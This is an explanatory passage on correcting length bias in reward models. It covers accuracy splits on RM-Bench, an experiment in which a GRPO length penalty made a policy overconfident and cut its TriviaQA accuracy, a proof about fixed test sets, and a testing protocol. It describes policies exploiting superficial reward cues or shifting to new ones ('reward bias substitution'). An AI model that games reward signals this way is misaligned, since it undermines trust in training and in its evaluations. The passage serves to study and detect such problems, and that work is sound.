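Accuracy can fall after a correction because the model no longer gains accuracy from a shortcut, or because it has lost information about quality. Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish these two causes, but splitting the pairs by cue often does. The next table uses the two-measurement example again, in which the original model uses length and all the labels are correct.

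| Reward model | All pairs | Better response longer | Better response shorter | Average of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.8% | 83.0% | 65.1% | 74.0% |
| Ignores length | 75.0% | 76.6% | 72.6% | 74.6% |
| Uses length but measures quality less precisely | 75.0% | 82.6% | 63.7% | 73.2% |
| Penalises length until the correlation is zero | 72.9% | 69.2% | 78.4% | 73.8% |

The second and third models have the same overall accuracy. The model that stopped using length lost accuracy where the better response was longer and gained more where it was shorter. The model that lost information became less accurate in both groups. The overcorrected model in the last row is the only one with higher accuracy on pairs where the better response is shorter.

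Averaging the accuracies of the two groups gives equal weight to pairs where the cue points to the right response and pairs where it points to the wrong one, so relying on the cue brings no net gain. If this average rises after the correction while overall accuracy falls, the lost accuracy probably came from relying on the cue. If both fall, the model has probably lost useful information or begun to penalize the cue, and the separate accuracies of the two groups usually show which.

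On RM-Bench, patterning left the average of Easy and Hard accuracy almost unchanged, at 65.0 per cent before and 65.1 after. If patterning had only shrunk the model's preference for style, the average should have risen to about 68 per cent, according to a rough calculation that treats style as a fixed bonus added to a normally distributed margin. Accuracy on Normal pairs, where both responses have the same style, fell by 1.5 points. Both results suggest that the model lost some information. Restoring the refusal pairs raised the average to 66.9 per cent and returned Normal accuracy to its original level, so those pairs accounted for much of the loss.

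These results are not an independent test, because Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench to compute the weights and consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing the target. A second version, with a separate target for each domain, avoided most of the safety problem and raised average RM-Bench accuracy by 1.7 points, but lost 4.3 points on RewardBench 2. That loss is unlikely to come from losing credit for favouring longer responses, because the longer responses in RewardBench 2's Focus domain tend to be wrong.

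### A length penalty that made a policy overconfident

A correction that looks good on held-out pairs can still fail when a policy trains on the corrected reward. In one such failure, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution, the policy is no longer rewarded for the original cue, so it changes in some other superficial way and its responses don't improve.

They tested this with the policy Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the Llama-based 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model. The training method was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt. They subtracted a length penalty from the reward:

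corrected reward = reward − λ × (number of tokens)/100.

They trained four policies at each of three values of λ. The table compares no penalty with the strongest one.

| Average over four policies | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Response length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

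Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, did not change, and sycophancy did not change significantly. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the correction had worked. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at the starting policy's levels, so the penalty caused the damage. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged hedging, which takes extra words and already gets low scores from reward models.

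The length penalty clearly harmed accuracy, but the reason is less certain. TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 points, while confidence rose by only 0.04. Shorter responses may have left the policy less room to recall and compare facts, in which case most of the damage would be better described as overcorrection than as a shift to a new cue. *One Bias After Another* also showed that this reward model had little preference for length to correct. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against adding a length penalty without checking the policy, but weaker evidence about what happens when a reward model does favour length.

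### Why a fixed test set cannot settle the question

Lamparth and colleagues define the outcome of a correction by comparing two policies, one trained on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. They check whether true quality improved and whether any superficial cue other than the target changed. They prove that no score computed on a fixed test set can always tell the outcomes apart, even if the tester knows the true quality of every test response. The proof covers accuracy, calibration and style-controlled benchmarks such as RM-Bench.

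The proof is an example in which each response has a length, a level of confidence and a quality, all on scales with a standard deviation of 1. The three are independent in the test set. The reward model adds them together, although only quality matters, and the correction subtracts length. All of this is the same in the four cases below, so every test score is the same too. The cases differ only in how the three features correlate in the responses the starting policy writes.

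With normally distributed features and the ideal trained policy described earlier, removing length from the reward changes the policy's average on any other feature by

−(correlation of that feature with length)/β.

With β = 1, the four starting policies give these results. The proof allows any small positive number in place of 0.1.

| Length's correlation with confidence | Length's correlation with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
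|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Better responses, but confidence also changes |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the last row, the policy's longer responses tend to be better, so rewarding length had been improving quality by accident. In the first row, longer responses tend to be worse. The test set contains neither pattern, so the developer can't use it to tell which policy they have.

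Confidence is in the row labelled "bias substitution" because the definition counts any change in another superficial cue, whether or not the policy is exploiting it. This seems an odd use of the term. Confidence rose in the experiment, which would require the starting policy's shorter responses to be more confident than its longer ones.

The theorem proves that such cases exist, but not that they are common. It also requires the starting policy's responses to differ from the test responses. If the test responses come from the starting policy and β is known, a tester can weight each one by e^(score/β) to estimate what the trained policy would do. That estimate becomes unreliable when training favours responses that the starting policy rarely writes, because the test set will contain few of them. The example uses normal distributions only to make the calculation easy.

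Even with one fixed policy, there is a second problem, because corrections often change the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by 2 leaves the accuracy unchanged but has the same effect on training as halving the drift penalty β. In the example above, subtracting length lowers the variance of the test scores from 3 to 2, so the same β holds the policy closer to its starting point. A correction can then look safer simply because the policy has moved less.

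Lamparth and colleagues also prove that measuring both trained policies is enough to tell the outcomes apart. This is almost true by definition, since the outcomes are defined by how the two policies differ. It is difficult in practice because the tester needs a good measure of true quality and a complete list of superficial cues. A test can rule out changes only in the cues it measures.

### Testing the corrected reward model in use

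Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training and found that none reported enough to establish success by their standard. Five showed true quality falling in at least one setting, two of them only when Lamparth and colleagues retested them. Another 12 reported better policies but did not track other superficial cues, and the remaining 13 did not measure policy quality. The review shows a gap in the evidence, not that most corrections fail, since many of the 12 may have worked as intended.

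A calibration by Huang and colleagues, one of the methods retested, fits a smooth curve of reward against length across all prompts and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval, this reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But within each prompt, which matters for best-of-N, all four newer reward models ended up with negative correlations, three of them larger in size than before the correction. The length-adjusted win rate fell below its original level for two reward models and rose for two others. On GSM8K, best-of-N accuracy dropped by 3.6 points for one model.

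A curve relating reward to length across prompts can mislead because prompts differ. If hard questions draw longer answers and lower scores, the curve partly reflects difficulty, and subtracting it changes the ranking of answers to the same question for a reason unrelated to their quality. The probe method from *One Bias After Another*, which two of the same researchers led, did better in this comparison but still lowered quality for one of the five reward models.

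Lamparth and colleagues recommend running the original and corrected reward models with best-of-N or a short period of reinforcement learning, using at least two starting policies from different model families. For each policy, the tester should compare:

- response length, to see whether the correction had its intended effect;
- stated confidence and sycophancy, the two cues they consider most likely to change along with length;
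- correctness, on questions with known answers;
- the spread of the reward model's scores before and after the correction.

Best-of-N takes less compute, since both reward models can score the same set of sampled responses, but it can miss problems that appear only when training changes what the policy writes. The correctness test should include open-ended questions, because multiple-choice accuracy was uninformative in the length-penalty experiment. It also needs enough of them to detect small falls in accuracy. With 500 questions and an accuracy near 56 per cent, the difference between two independent results has a standard error of about 3 points, so a fall of 15 points would be obvious but a fall of 3 would not.

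If correctness falls, the tester can repeat the run with a quarter, half and three-quarters of the correction. The full correction was too strong if any of these strengths improves on the uncorrected model. If every strength makes the responses worse, the correction is probably removing something that the reward model needs to recognise good answers.
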